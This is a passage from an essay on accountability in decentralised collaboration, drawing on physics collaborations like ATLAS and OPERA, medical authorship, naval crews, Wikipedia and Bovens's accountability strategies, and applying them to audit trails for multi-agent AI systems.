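The philosopher Imre Lakatos, whose criticisms Hartl summarises, objected that scientists can agree with one another while their field degenerates. If they rely only on their own intuitive judgements, nobody can tell whether a change of opinion is progress. All four specialists in the chain might have learned the same faulty statistical test as students. Each would check a neighbour's paper, see the test applied as taught, and approve it, as would any additional referees with the same training.

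Polanyi conceded that scientific opinion is sometimes mistaken and may suppress original work for a time. He thought scientists had to take that risk, because without discipline cranks would overrun the journals. Other scientists had rejected his own theory of how gases stick to solid surfaces (adsorption). It later turned out to be true, but he wrote that he did not complain. In a 1963 article, which Jones excerpts in *Orthodoxy and Dissent*, he called the authority of scientific opinion indispensable and its dangers "an unceasing menace to scientific progress".

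Polanyi expected the high value scientists place on originality to correct their mistakes eventually. Planck's quantum theory took eleven years to win final acceptance, but thirty years after that Planck's reputation was approaching Newton's. However, scientists did eventually change their minds about both Planck's theory and Polanyi's own, so these cases cannot show how many errors survive. Polanyi also believed that physicists had missed nothing by ignoring Rayleigh's experiment, but he described his own explanation of Rayleigh's results as only a possible one.

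Some fields may have no neighbours close enough to check them. CASTAC's *Academography and Disciplinary Ethnocentrism* quotes the psychologist Donald Campbell's 1969 complaint that academics pile up similar specialities and leave gaps between disciplines. Hodgson (2022) reports in *Donald T. Campbell on the institutions of scientific knowledge* that Campbell's remedy was to create narrow specialities that cross disciplinary boundaries. These could supply missing links in Polanyi's chains, though they would not help with the statistical test that everyone had learned wrongly.

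### Answering to the public

Scientists who catch every error might still neglect what the people paying them need. In *The New Republic of Science*, Pielke (2026) argues that scientists must be democratically accountable to the public because they make claims on its money and trust. The Issues contributor who brought up Bush adds that autonomy made scientists arrogant, and that peer review lets high-status scientists make poorly supported claims about priorities with little challenge. Hartl also wants some public control over research projects, partly on moral grounds. He cites the Stanford prison experiment as morally objectionable whatever it taught psychologists.

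Polanyi's main reply was that nobody can steer science towards useful results, because nobody can predict them. "You can kill or mutilate the advance of science," he wrote, "you cannot shape it." On a BBC programme in January 1945, a few months before the first atomic bomb exploded, he and Bertrand Russell could not think of any technical use for the theory of relativity, which was then forty years old.

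The story shows that two clever people failed to foresee one application. Money for malaria research could still be more likely to help malaria patients than money for astronomy. The story also doesn't count against Hartl's moral point, since Polanyi agreed that society can stop research it abhors.

He also replied on political grounds that universities should honestly ask voters to support science for the sake of discovery itself, which he believed the public cared about. Voters would have some power, since they could refuse, but no say in what scientists study. Polanyi admitted that a society run on these principles would look "irresponsible" and "selfish" to a socialist, and he accepted this for the sake of discovery. A more recent and more cautious defence, in another letter to Issues, is that careless changes to scientists' funding and incentives could destroy a community that would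 be very hard to rebuild.

The philosopher Philip Kitcher sought a position between public control and rule by experts. *COARA will not save science from the tyranny of administrative evaluation* (2024) explains that he rejected a simple majority vote on which problems to study, because voters might not know what is possible or how their choice would affect others. But he did not want to leave the choice to scientists alone. Choosing problems and judging results are separate tasks. A public body could decide that hospital infections deserve more research and leave scientists to judge the individual studies. Polanyi's overlapping neighbourhoods are a plausible way to judge those studies. He opposed letting the public choose the problems mostly because it is hard to predict which research will be useful, but scientists find that hard too.

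## Large research collaborations, and who vouches for their results

In Polanyi's account of science, a reader who doubts a paper can ask its author. In 2015 the teams behind two experiments at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, published a joint measurement of the mass of the Higgs boson with 5,154 listed authors. Habgood-Coote (2024) points out in *What's the Point of Authors?* that many of them had no part in the research or the writing, or had never read the paper, and some were dead. Physicists have good reasons to trust the measurement, but they cannot rely on every author having checked it.

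The members of a large research collaboration depend on one another to produce a single result, so these collaborations resemble multi-agent systems more closely than Polanyi's separate laboratories do.

### Coordination around a detector

The sociologist Karin Knorr Cetina began observing physicists at CERN in 1987 and spent years attending and taping their meetings. In *How Superorganisms Change* (Knorr-Cetina, 1995) and her book *Epistemic Cultures* (1999), she described how they ran experiments lasting up to twenty years without a central control hierarchy. No one person collected all the information, decided what needed doing and gave everyone else orders.

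The physicists came from independent institutes around the world, which pooled money and staff to build a detector, a machine several storeys high that records particle collisions. Knorr Cetina called the detector a pacemaker. Each group knew its own part of the machine in great detail, and the state of that part largely determined what the group did next. For example, if a component had to be installed before the magnet, nobody needed to order its builders to hurry.

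Groups kept track of one another by reporting constantly. Most talks at meetings were status reports on what a group had been doing with its equipment, data or calculations and what problems it had run into. At conferences, physicists summarised whole experiments, and others then summarised those summaries. Knorr Cetina thought that members could see from these reports how the experiment stood, and so did not need a central office to tell them.

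The physicists also avoided explicit decisions where they could. In 1989 the head of online operations on one experiment worried that the old computer recording the data might not last through the next run. The physicist asked the manufacturer what share of the time such computers still worked after one, two, ten and fifteen years, rather than proposing a date to replace it. Those figures alone would not have settled the matter, but the physicists could have used them to estimate data losses and repair costs, and continued until one option looked obviously sensible.

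This way of deciding makes it harder to hold anyone accountable. When groups with rival detector technologies competed for a place in a new experiment, each tried to show with simulations and prototypes that its technology was better. A group with a sound technology could still lose because it had too few people or too little money for that work. Dropping the technology would then seem the obvious choice, and a physicist who later suspected a mistake would have trouble finding anyone who had made it.

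Members who gave public talks spoke for the experiment, not for themselves. A physicist could present a result without having worked on it, and the collaboration often chose speakers who had given few talks or who needed exposure to get a job. That seems fair to young physicists, but the speaker may be unable to answer a hard question from the audience.

The collaboration also could not take legal action against a member that failed to do its share, because institutes joined by informal agreement, at most with a letter or "document of understanding" that had no legal force. Knorr Cetina thought that trust made supervision unnecessary, because physicists expected to need one another for future experiments. Presumably an institute known for late or careless work would struggle to find partners.

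### How much of ATLAS is unmanaged

Knorr Cetina conceded in a note that the experiments had some rules and structures. ATLAS, one of the two experiments behind the Higgs measurement, has many. Hans Falk Hoffmann, who worked in such collaborations for decades, calls their hierarchies "rather flat" in *The Role of Open and Global Communication in Particle Physics* (Hoffmann, 2012). But the ATLAS proposal of 1994, which he cites as typical, set out the responsibilities of every member and institute. It also provided for regular elections, limited terms for officers, and a meeting of the whole collaboration as the ultimate authority.

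As ATLAS grew, its members gave more of this authority to a collaboration board, on which the institutes have votes. The board sets policy and elects a spokesperson, who leads the experiment with help from an executive board and coordinators for the detector and the physics analyses. Memoranda of understanding specify what each institute and funding agency will build or pay for, but they are still not legally binding, so Knorr Cetina's point about failing members applies to ATLAS too. Before a paper goes to a journal, a small editorial board drawn from the collaboration examines the analysis, and then all members can comment on the draft.

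The spokesperson of ATLAS is not a central controller. Universities and laboratories employ most of the physicists, and the spokesperson cannot dismiss them or make a university in another country put more people on a task. The experiment's leaders can persuade colleagues, represent the experiment to funders, and hold back a paper that isn't ready.

Members' emails give some idea of how hierarchical ATLAS is in practice. Between November 2010 and March 2013, a period that includes the discovery of the Higgs boson, about 750 members exchanged emails on a large sample of its internal mailing lists. They replied to people who usually got many replies and to people who usually got few in about the proportions expected by chance. In a strict hierarchy, important people might be expected to reply mostly to one another.

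However, the emails also fell into six clusters with little traffic between them. Five corresponded to working groups on particular ways a Higgs boson can decay. Among the 20 most active members, the one who spread replies most evenly across the clusters was one of the two official coordinators of the Higgs groups. Emails leave out meetings and lunch conversations, which Knorr Cetina thought mattered a great deal, but the pattern suggests that day-to-day work within a group needs little management, while someone is assigned to combine the groups' results.

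The difference between ATLAS and Knorr Cetina's account may be partly due to size and date. She did much of her fieldwork on an older and smaller experiment, and *When Authorship Isn't Enough*, a study based on interviews with high-energy physicists, observes that collaborations increasingly resemble organisations as they grow. The experiments she watched were also subject to outside authority, since CERN had to approve them and funders had to pay for them. Members made most of the big choices, about technology and partners, in the years before approval, when by her account friendships broke and "strategy is rampant". They could later work without much direction partly because they had already fought over the design, just as Carlini's agents could build on an architecture that was there from the start.

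Physicists also rely on a check from outside the collaboration. Two independent and competing experiments, ATLAS and CMS, look for the same particles at the same collider, which Hoffmann calls the "ultimate quality control" on any discovery. Comparing their results is a good way to catch mistakes that only one experiment makes, but it is less effective at catching mistakes in anything both experiments use, such as the community's programs for simulating collisions and the passage of particles through matter.

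### The neutrinos that seemed to outrun light

OPERA, an experiment under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy, detected neutrinos that CERN sent through the ground from 730 kilometres away. In September 2011 the collaboration of about 160 members announced that the neutrinos arrived about 60 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) sooner than light would have. That would have contradicted Einstein's special theory of relativity. The paper contained no interpretation of the result, and OPERA's leaders invited other physicists to look for a mistake. Some members thought the announcement was premature and kept their names off the paper.

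Outsiders soon had strong reasons to disbelieve the result. Theorists calculated that neutrinos travelling so fast would lose much of their energy on the way, and ICARUS, another experiment in the same underground laboratory, detected no such loss. But this evidence didn't show where the mistake was.

One suspected source of error was the beam. CERN had been sending neutrinos in pulses about 10,000 nanoseconds long, so OPERA had to infer a difference of 60 nanoseconds statistically from more than 15,000 detections. That autumn CERN sent pulses only about 3 nanoseconds long, so OPERA could time neutrinos individually. Twenty of them arrived early by about the same amount as before. This ruled out a mistake in the statistics, but the physicists had used the same clocks, so the repeat could not reveal a fault in them.

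Members of OPERA found such a fault when they rechecked the timing equipment that winter. An optical fibre that carried a GPS time signal to the experiment's main clock had a loose connector. Too little light got through, so the equipment registered the signal about 73 nanoseconds late. This made the clock lag, so the neutrinos seemed to arrive early. An oscillator that ran slightly fast had shifted the result by about 15 nanoseconds in the other direction, which hid part of the connector's effect.

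OPERA disclosed both problems in February 2012. In March, ICARUS reported its own timing of the neutrinos, which agreed with the speed of light. Physicists used a neighbouring detector, LVD, to work out when the connector had come loose. Some cosmic-ray particles pass through both LVD and OPERA, and the detectors' times for them had been out of step by about 73 nanoseconds from mid-2008 until the end of 2011. The other experiments could show that OPERA was wrong and for how long, but finding the cause required access to OPERA's equipment.

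At the end of March, the leaders of OPERA's member groups voted on a motion of no confidence in the spokesperson, Antonio Ereditato, and the physics coordinator, Dario Autiero. The motion failed, but both resigned. The quarrel was about their leadership, especially whether they had gone public before the collaboration had done enough checks, rather than about who had left a connector loose. Ereditato maintained that OPERA had acted with full scientific rigour throughout and complained that others had sensationalised the result.

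This comes close to accountability in Bovens's sense, even though no contract or court was involved. The group leaders were a forum that could pass judgement, and the two men stood to lose their positions. This was possible because OPERA had official posts, and members could ask the people who held them to explain the decision to announce. It is harder to say who should answer for the more than three years that passed without a check that would have found the fault, and the resignations did not settle that question.

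### Research that nobody can justify as a whole

Once someone found OPERA's loose connector, any physicist could understand what had gone wrong. The philosopher Rebecca Kukla thinks that in some research nobody could give such an explanation. In *Author TBD* (2012), Kukla argued that the decentralised studies medicine treats as its gold standard are "in an important sense unauthored". Kukla starts with scandals over ghostwriting, in which drug companies conceal who wrote a medical paper, and argues that ghostwriting only extends authorship practices researchers already accept. In one 2011 issue of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, for example, five research articles had between 6 and 27 authors each. Most of these authors wrote on behalf of larger groups, and appendices listed hundreds more collaborators.

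With Eric Winsberg and Bryce Huebner, Kukla developed this into an account of "radically collaborative" research, in which many specialists work at many institutions and nobody has a central view from which to put all their work together. The philosophers' examples are multi-site medical trials, climate modelling and high-energy physics.

Research can involve many people without being radically collaborative. In the 1790s Gaspard de Prony produced mathematical tables using a workforce that included unemployed hairdressers, who only had to add and subtract. Habgood-Coote reports that Huebner, Kukla and Winsberg consider Prony in effect the single author of the tables, even though many people produced them, because he controlled the method and could defend or correct the results.

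The three philosophers argue that radically collaborative research lacks someone who can justify the value judgements. A scientist who decides how much evidence is enough has to weigh the risk of accepting a false claim against the risk of rejecting a true one. The evidence cannot settle how to weigh them, because that depends on how bad each mistake would be. Critics can ask one person who makes all these judgements to defend them, but when hundreds of people make them separately, each according to their own interests, there may be no consistent policy for anyone to defend.

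Suppose three hospitals each test a drug on 100 patients, and each sees 10 patients with a mild rash that the drug may have caused. Doctors at the first hospital are most afraid of missing a side effect, so they record all 10. Those at the second record 5. Those at the third are more afraid of losing a useful drug, so they record none. The published paper reports a rash in 15 of 300 patients, or 5%. The figure would have been 10% if all three hospitals had followed the first one's approach, and zero if they had followed the third's. Nobody chose 5% as the right balance between the two risks, and if the forms contain only a yes or a no for each patient, nobody can reconstruct how the figure came about.

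This is worse than the problem of many hands, where an investigator with good enough records may be able to find out who did what. Here the investigator might interview every doctor, get a reasonable explanation from each, and still have no justification for the published number.

The organisers of a trial can prevent this confusion by defining a rash in advance or by having one committee classify every case, and many do. Kukla doubts that such procedures will easily secure accountability. Someone also has to decide which patients to exclude, what to do about missing data and which statistical model to use, and the people who make one of these choices may not be competent to judge the others. I expect the strength of this argument to vary a lot from study to study.

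 The argument is strongest where many such choices remain open and would change the result.

Karyn Freedman holds that how much evidence people need for a claim depends on how much they care whether it is true. Kukla objected that the people they rely on have also set standards of evidence to suit their own interests, and have relied on others who did the same, in an endless chain of hidden standards. In *Group Accountability Versus Justified Belief* (Freedman, 2015), Freedman replies that a reader's own belief can still be justified. Her example is a tennis fan who overhears in a grocery store that Roger Federer has lost a match. The fan cares a great deal, so she rings her partner, who confirms it. Even if she was unlucky, and the stranger was careless and the partner was joking, it was reasonable for her to believe them.

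That seems right about belief, but Freedman accepts that accountability is a real problem for decentralised research groups. A doctor who reads the drug trial carefully may be justified in prescribing the drug, but if a patient then develops a rash, nobody can explain to them why the paper said 5%. On Freedman's view, the patient also needs more evidence than a casual reader because they have more at stake. If the hospitals never recorded how they made their judgements, that evidence may not exist.

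### Splitting up the author

Medical journals have tried to solve the problem by restricting who counts as an author. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors requires every author to have contributed substantially to the research, helped to write or revise the paper, approved the final version, and agreed to be accountable for all aspects of the work. To meet the last condition, authors must ensure that someone investigates and resolves questions about any part of the paper, but they need not know all the answers themselves.

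Making everyone answer for everything encourages authors to check one another's work, but it takes a lot of their time. The rules also fit poorly with a real division of labour. If some people only collect the data and others only write, there may be nobody who meets all four conditions, which would leave the paper without a legitimate author.

In 1997 Drummond Rennie, Veronica Yank and Linda Emanuel proposed replacing authors with contributors, who did the work, and guarantors, who take responsibility for the integrity of the whole. Medical journals adopted a weaker version, keeping the list of authors and adding a statement at the end of who did what, sometimes with a named guarantor. A later scheme, CRediT, sorts contributions into 14 types, from software to supervision, but assigns no responsibility for the result. Even recording who did what may be impractical in the largest collaborations.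 According to Habgood-Coote, CERN does not gather information about who worked on a particular paper.

Habgood-Coote thinks stricter definitions of authorship cannot work because people expect authorship to do incompatible things. It is supposed to credit everyone who helped and also to identify people who believe the paper and can defend it, and these are often different people. While asking researchers about their habits, Habgood-Coote heard of a team that cut parts of a paper to avoid the awkwardness of naming a contributor who doubted its main claim. Habgood-Coote proposes replacing the author with four roles, which one person or several can hold. The last column of this table applies these roles to OPERA, which did not use them.

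| Role | What the holder answers for | In the OPERA case |
|---|---|---|
| Contributor | Their own part of the work | Installing and testing the timing equipment |
| Writer | Sincerity, consistency, and claiming only what is known | How the paper described the early arrival |
| Spokesperson | Responding to criticism and deciding on retraction | Dealing with critics and correcting the result |
| Guarantor | The truth of every claim in the paper | The whole measurement, including the clocks |

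In Habgood-Coote's account, the spokesperson has a narrower job than the elected spokesperson of ATLAS or OPERA, who also leads the experiment. The guarantor has the most demanding role. If a contributor was careless or lied, both the contributor and the guarantor must answer for it, even if the guarantor didn't know. A guarantor therefore has a strong reason to check other people's work before signing.

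The roles would make some current practices easier to understand. When a research team is found to have committed malpractice, one person generally gets the blame, as Sprevak (2022) discusses in *Commentary on ‘Socially Extended Scientific Knowledge’*. Yet in a survey of retractions from the journal *Science*, K. Brad Wray and Line Edslev Andersen found that in most cases all the authors had signed the notice, whether the cause was fraud or an honest mistake. These practices are consistent if one person answers as a contributor for the bad work while the whole team answers for withdrawing the paper.

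But dividing the roles does not ensure that anyone can fill them. Habgood-Coote grants that in radically collaborative research there may be nobody who can guarantee the whole, and suggests three responses. The team could leave the role empty, do more work until someone can take it on, or make the collaboration itself the guarantor. Leaving the role empty would at least warn readers that nobody vouches for the result. A collaboration that acted as guarantor would have a reason to set up good internal reviews, as ATLAS has done. It is less clear what it would mean to hold a collaboration to its word when it has no legal standing and its members will eventually disperse.

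Somebody who cannot vouch for every claim may still be able to give a weaker guarantee than Habgood-Coote's, promising that particular checks took place, that records of the important judgements exist, and that someone will investigate complaints. The fourth condition in the medical journals' rules is close to this. An elected spokesperson could reasonably make such a promise for thousands of physicists, and lose the post for breaking it.

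No one gave either kind of guarantee for the saline order, but the hospital could have named a person to give the weaker one. Before any order went out, that person would have promised that someone had tested whether "600" meant the same thing to the sender and the recipient.

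## Organisations that coordinate without a manager

Physicists in a large collaboration need few orders, partly because they can tell from other groups' reports what to do next. Organisation theorists have asked when people in other kinds of work can also coordinate with few orders. Two of the best field studies took place on American naval vessels, where crews coordinated much of their work among themselves, although a commander was accountable for the whole ship.

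### When mutual adjustment works

The sociologist James Thompson (not the Dennis Thompson who named the problem of many hands) argued in *Organizations in Action* (1967) that the best way to coordinate people depends on how their tasks are connected. The branches of a bank rarely need anything from one another, so common rules are enough. In a factory where one workshop's output is the next one's input, someone also has to draw up a schedule. When work goes back and forth between groups, they must keep telling each other what has changed. For example, an airline's mechanics supply aircraft that are fit to fly, and its pilots bring back aircraft that need repairs.

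Thompson called this back-and-forth coordination mutual adjustment. It takes more talking and more decisions than following rules or a schedule. He therefore expected organisations to put people who must coordinate this way into small, local groups with some autonomy, and to use less demanding methods between groups (Nickols, 2019, *The Propositions of James D. Thompson*).

Henry Mintzberg, a management scholar, expanded the list of methods in 1979. In *Structure in Fives* (Mintzberg, 1983), he explained them with an invented potter, Ms Raku. She and her first assistant coordinate by talking. Once seven people share the studio, someone trips over a pail of glaze and a batch of hanging planters comes out fuchsia by mistake, so she appoints a manager to supervise. As the firm grows, it standardises the work with written instructions for each step. An organisation can also standardise outputs,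 for example by requiring clay in four-pound lumps, or skills, by hiring people with the same training. Observers of one three-hour heart operation noticed almost no informal communication between surgeons and anaesthetists, who already knew what to expect of one another.

Mintzberg expected organisations to move from mutual adjustment to supervision and then to standards as they grew and their work became more complicated, but to return to mutual adjustment for the most complicated work. When engineers first set out to put a man on the moon, nobody could specify all the jobs in advance, so thousands of specialists had to adapt to one another as they learned. Mintzberg also thought most organisations mix all five coordination methods.

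The AI teams described earlier also mixed methods of coordination. Carlini's agents adjusted to one another through lock files and shared code, but his tests standardised their output, and their skills were standardised because all 16 were copies of one model. The saline agents hardly adjusted to one another and relied instead on a standard order form, which left out the unit.

How an organisation coordinates affects whom an outsider can question. A supervisor can answer for a subordinate's work, and whoever wrote a standard can answer for its gaps, but mutual adjustment provides no such person. Thompson expected organisations to judge units that coordinate this way by how much confidence neighbouring units have in them. This resembles Polanyi's account of reputation among scientists and has the same drawback for an outsider with a complaint.

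### A ship's position that no one person computes

The anthropologist Edwin Hutchins was on a naval ship for another project and spent his last few hours aboard on the bridge. He recorded 61 engine and helm commands in the 75 minutes it took the ship to come into port, but the navigation team interested him more. He wrote about such teams in *Cognition in the Wild* (Hutchins, 1995).

Near land, the team has to work out the ship's position every few minutes. Two sailors, one on each side of the bridge, sight landmarks through an instrument that gives the direction of each. They read these bearings over a telephone to a recorder, who writes them in a log. A plotter then draws each bearing on the chart as a line through the landmark, and the ship should be where three lines cross. In practice the lines form a small triangle, and the plotter takes a large one as a sign that something is wrong.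 The plotter then estimates where the ship will be next and chooses landmarks for the next round.

The plotter doesn't sight the landmarks, but works from bearings taken by sailors who don't see the chart. Hutchins argued that the team, with its instruments and charts, carries out a computation that no member does alone.

AcaWiki's *The technology of team navigation*, a summary of a chapter by Hutchins, explains that knowledge is distributed so that the team can survive one member's failure. The team would be fragile if each person knew only one job. The stations are also close enough together for senior sailors to oversee, help and take over from junior ones, according to the University of St Andrews' *Career Trajectory Through Different Roles*.

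Hutchins was watching when a team lost an important instrument. In *Organizing Work by Adaptation* (Hutchins, 1991), he describes a large ship that suffered an engineering breakdown while entering a harbour. The gyrocompass failed, so the sailors could no longer read true bearings directly. They could measure only the angle between a landmark and the ship's bow, and someone had to add three numbers to each angle:

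true bearing = angle from bow + magnetic compass heading + compass error + local magnetic variation

If a landmark was 40 degrees to the right of the bow, the compass read 20 degrees, its error was 2 and the local variation was 14, the team added the four numbers to get a true bearing of 76 degrees. They had to repeat this calculation while the ship was moving.

At first the recorder and the plotter divided the arithmetic differently from one bearing to the next. After a rather chaotic search, they reached a stable division of labour that was about as good as a designer could have hoped for, though nobody had designed it. Each man had adjusted to what the other gave him, and Hutchins concluded that the team found the solution before any of its members understood it.

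This example comes from one team on one day, so it shows that such a thing can happen but not how often. If the new division of labour had produced a wrong position, no one could have explained why the team divided the work that way, because no one had chosen it. An investigator could still have reworked the sums from the log and the chart. The navy would also have known who was answerable for the ship, because the navigation team supplied positions to the officer directing the ship's movements, and that officer served under a captain.

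### Acting with the whole flight deck in mind

In *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987) reported their surprise at how little aircraft carrier crews relied on orders to launch and recover aircraft on a short, crowded, moving deck. Although the ship had a steep formal hierarchy with strong means of enforcing it, officers from different units planned the next day's flights by arguing in person and over the phone. Each officer pressed the other units for support and resisted demands that would endanger their own, and superiors stepped in only to settle the rare impasse.

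During flights, even the lowest-ranking sailor on deck had a duty to stop operations, without asking anyone first, on seeing certain dangers. Superiors might review or criticise the decision later, but they didn't punish a sailor who turned out to be wrong, and they often publicly praised one who was right.

Many people also checked one another. As an aircraft came in to land, almost everyone involved talked continually over several channels, so that somebody would notice a mistake. In the room from which the ship would direct a battle, some people were "just watching" others work. Units normally ran below capacity so that they could take over the tasks of a unit that failed. Rochlin and colleagues considered this an efficient kind of backup, because a ship has little room for extra crew.

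Weick and Roberts (1993), in *Collective Mind in Organizations*, tried to explain why flight-deck crews on aircraft carriers make so few serious errors. They divided each sailor's part in the work into three: contributing an action, representing (picturing how everyone's actions fit together) and subordinating (shaping the action to suit the joint task). They called this "heedful interrelating" and predicted that crews would make fewer errors as they did more of it.

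Suppose a sailor setting the tension of the cable that stops a landing aircraft hears over the radio that the next pilot has burned less fuel than planned. A sailor who pictures the whole landing will realise that the aircraft is heavier than expected and query the scheduled figure, while one who thinks only about the cable will use it. The checking agent in the saline case was like the second sailor, because it compared the order with the forecast without any picture of what would arrive at the hospital.

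Weick later wrote that people who keep the whole group in mind can also fill a role that someone else has left. This is plausible, but the theory's description of groups is stronger than the evidence for it, because Weick and Roberts studied organisations already known for reliability. A researcher could easily call a crew heedful just because it had avoided accidents, so a fair test would have to measure heed separately from accidents and include crews that failed.

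Rochlin and colleagues thought the crews still needed rank, which they called the lubricant of the informal processes. Because everyone's standing was largely settled, people had less reason to compete, and the researchers rarely saw anyone hoard information.

Rank also determined who was accountable for the ship. One carrier's commanding officer told the researchers that "a hundred things I have no control over" could go wrong and wreck his career. Tom Mercer, who commanded the carrier that Weick and Roberts studied, was responsible for 6,000 people, according to Talking About Organizations' *With Special Guest U.S. Navy Rear Admiral Tom Mercer*.

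This arrangement conflicts with Matthias's premise that it is fair to hold people responsible only for what they can control. I think the navy's practice is defensible as long as answering for the ship doesn't mean taking the blame for everything that happens on it. An officer who accepts the command can be expected to explain what happened, and has a strong reason to train the crew well. Ending that officer's career over a sailor's unforeseeable mistake is harder to justify.

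### Traces left in shared work

Unlike a flight crew, some groups coordinate without talking to one another. The French biologist Pierre-Paul Grassé coined the word "stigmergy" in 1959 to describe how termites build. A termite deposits a pellet of soil, which prompts other termites to add theirs nearby, and a pillar rises without any termite directing the others. In general, stigmergy is coordination through traces that participants leave in the work.

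Wikipedia's editors coordinate without a manager much of the time. When an editor links to an article that doesn't exist yet, the link appears in red, and a stranger who sees it years later may write the article. Another editor marks a sentence as needing a source, and somebody else finds one. These editors need not meet or even be active in the same year.

Unlike termites, editors also leave a record of who did what. Each article's history stores its earlier versions, with the time of each change and the account or network address it came from. Anyone can compare two versions, ask an editor about a change on a discussion page, or restore the older text. Administrators can lock an article or block an account. An editor can thus be an actor in Bovens's sense, with other editors as the forum.

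In May 2005 someone added a false claim to Wikipedia's article about the journalist John Seigenthaler, saying that he had been a suspect in the assassinations of John and Robert Kennedy. It stayed there for about four months. The article's edit history showed exactly when the claim was added, but identified its author only by a network address. An outside critic of Wikipedia traced the address to a delivery company in Nashville, where an employee admitted writing the text as a joke, apologised to Seigenthaler and resigned.

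Many open-source projects let only trusted people change the official code directly. In Linux, contributors send their changes to the maintainer of the relevant part, and each change includes a line in which its author certifies the right to submit it. Maintainers who pass the change on add their own names. The history therefore identifies both the author and the maintainers who passed the change on, so a user who finds a fault has someone to ask.

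Maintainers can be dishonest too. In 2024 an engineer discovered a back door in xz, a compression tool included in many versions of Linux. A maintainer using the name Jia Tan had added it after spending about two years earning the project's trust. Part of the malicious code was in the packages that users downloaded but not in the public history of the source code. Investigators could trace the back door to an account, but not to an identifiable person.

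### Leaders whom nobody appointed

Groups that reject formal posts may still have leaders. Jo Freeman made this argument in *The Tyranny of Structurelessness* (1972), replying to the many members of the American women's liberation movement who favoured groups without leaders or structure. She argued that no group is structureless. People who work together for any length of time develop some way of dividing tasks and power, and refusing to write it down only hides it.

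Freeman thought power in a group without a manager would usually go to a circle of friends. They talk between meetings, listen to one another more than to newcomers, and know how the group really makes decisions. The group cannot revoke their authority because it never gave them any, and they can deny having it. Journalists wanted someone to quote, so they picked prominent women as spokespeople for a movement that had not chosen them and could not replace them. In Bovens's terms, a forum may exist, but it cannot get anyone to admit to being the actor.

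Freeman's *The Tyranny of Structurelessness* recommends that a group delegate particular tasks by democratic procedures, require the people who accept them to answer to the group, spread and rotate the tasks, and give all members access to information and resources. Freeman accepted that an unstructured group could work well if it was small and similar in outlook, had a specific task, communicated a great deal and needed little specialisation. Thompson expected much the same of mutual adjustment, as did Mintzberg in the simplest cases.

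Cathy Levine replied in *The Tyranny of Tyranny* (1974), published in *Black Rose*, that Freeman had maligned a deliberate political strategy. Levine argued that small groups built on trust protect against domination better than formal rules do, because members can confront a domineering person directly. That may well be true of eight people who know one another, but such groups offer little protection to newcomers and outsiders, whom Freeman thought an informal elite could most easily ignore.

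According to Nickols's list of his propositions, Thompson expected an inner circle to emerge where power is widely dispersed, and thought the organisation would be immobilised without an effective one. If he was right, a group can't simply abolish this informal leadership, but it can decide how members join the inner circle and how the rest of the group can remove them.

Evidence from self-managing firms only partly supports Freeman. The video game company Valve told new employees in a 2012 handbook that nobody reported to anybody else. Jeri Ellsworth, an engineer whom Valve dismissed the following year, said that the company had a hidden layer of powerful managers and compared it to a high school. Freeman would predict this, but the account comes from one former employee.

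*Tightening the Iron Cage* (1993) is James Barker's field study of a small American electronics manufacturer that had replaced its supervisors with self-managing teams. The workers agreed on shared values, such as finishing orders on time, and gradually turned them into strict rules about things like punctuality. One worker told Barker that he used to be able to chat when the boss was away, but now the whole team was watching him. Colleagues held each other closely accountable, perhaps too closely, although senior managers still ran the company.

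Formal posts alone do not solve Freeman's problem either. In *Laboratories of Oligarchy?* (2014), Aaron Shaw and Benjamin Mako Hill studied 683 wikis, websites that their readers can edit. As the wikis grew, they became less likely to appoint new administrators, and existing administrators undid more of experienced contributors' work. Everyone could see who the administrators were, but the wikis seem to have lacked the rotation that Freeman recommended.

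### Four ways to assign responsibility

A forum that faces a complex organisation still has to decide whom to call to account. *Public Accountability* (Bovens, 2005) distinguishes four strategies for dealing with the problem of many hands in a large public organisation. Each is reasonable in some cases but has a serious weakness.

A forum can treat the organisation as a single actor and hold it to account for the joint result, as courts often do when they impose corporate liability. The forum then doesn't have to establish which official did what. But this approach assumes that the organisation will learn from the experience, and organisations often put other objectives ahead of outside norms. A penalty may also come too late or fall on innocent staff, and when a public body pays a fine, the money comes from taxpayers.

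Alternatively, the person at the top of the hierarchy, such as a minister or chief executive, can answer for everyone below, while subordinates answer to their own superiors. Whoever demands an account then knows at once whom to call. However, information reaches the top late and incomplete, and Bovens found that ministers in several countries had come to answer only for matters they personally knew about and could influence. This arrangement can also be harsh, as when Derek Lewis, the head of the British prison service, lost his job over an escape by IRA prisoners despite having met nearly all the targets in his contract.

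Under a collective strategy, the forum may pick any member and hold that person accountable for the whole organisation's conduct. Bovens found this hard to reconcile with ordinary ideas of guilt. In the frauds at Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, the forum would treat a director who ordered secret accounts the same as a statistician who only processed data. But he thought the strategy could suit small bodies whose members decide together as equals.

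Judging each person by their own contribution is usually the fairest option, but it takes the most investigation and assumes that they were free to act differently. Superiors and colleagues may have pressed them to conform, so Bovens also wanted protection for whistle-blowers.

Holding individuals to account too strictly can also change how they decide. Bovens describes an experiment by Adelberg and Batson in which people had to divide scholarship money among poor students when there was not enough for everyone. Participants who knew they would have to justify their decisions gave nearly everyone a similar small grant, which left most students with too little to continue studying. Those who expected no scrutiny gave adequate grants to the neediest and nothing to the rest. A later review by Lerner and Tetlock found that people think more carefully when they expect questions about how they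 decided rather than only about the outcome. The carriers' rule for stopping flights fits this finding, because superiors could question the decision without punishing a sailor for guessing wrong.

The strategies can be combined. On a carrier, the commanding officer answers for the ship, and a sailor can still answer for having ignored a danger. But all four strategies rely on the organisation having a boundary, and the saline order crossed the boundaries of three organisations. A forum could call the hospital, the checking firm and the supplier to account separately, or call the head of each, but no one headed all three. Holding any one organisation accountable for the whole would be unfair unless it had agreed to that in advance. Judging each contribution separately would be fairer, but all three organisations could then show that they had done their own part as agreed, and the clinic would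 still have no explanation for its nine days without saline.

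## Records that show which agent did what

Whichever of Bovens's four strategies a forum chooses, it has to find out what each agent did. The logs that agent systems already keep may not show this reliably. Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, point out that programmers built these logs for debugging, so an outsider cannot tell from them which program made each entry, whether the entries are in the right order or whether any are missing. This is usually acceptable in debugging because nobody has a reason to lie, but the hospital, the checking firm and the supplier would all have one in a dispute over who pays for 5,400 unwanted bags of saline.

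### An audit trail for one order

If the hospital's log contains only the line "order sent, quantity 600" and the name of a login that several programs share, the hospital could make the log useful as evidence by adding a few details.

To record which agent did what, a system would first give each agent a persistent identity. Reid and colleagues want identifiers for individual running copies, not only for types of agent. If three copies of a purchasing agent were running under one identifier, an investigator could not tell which copy's memory to examine.

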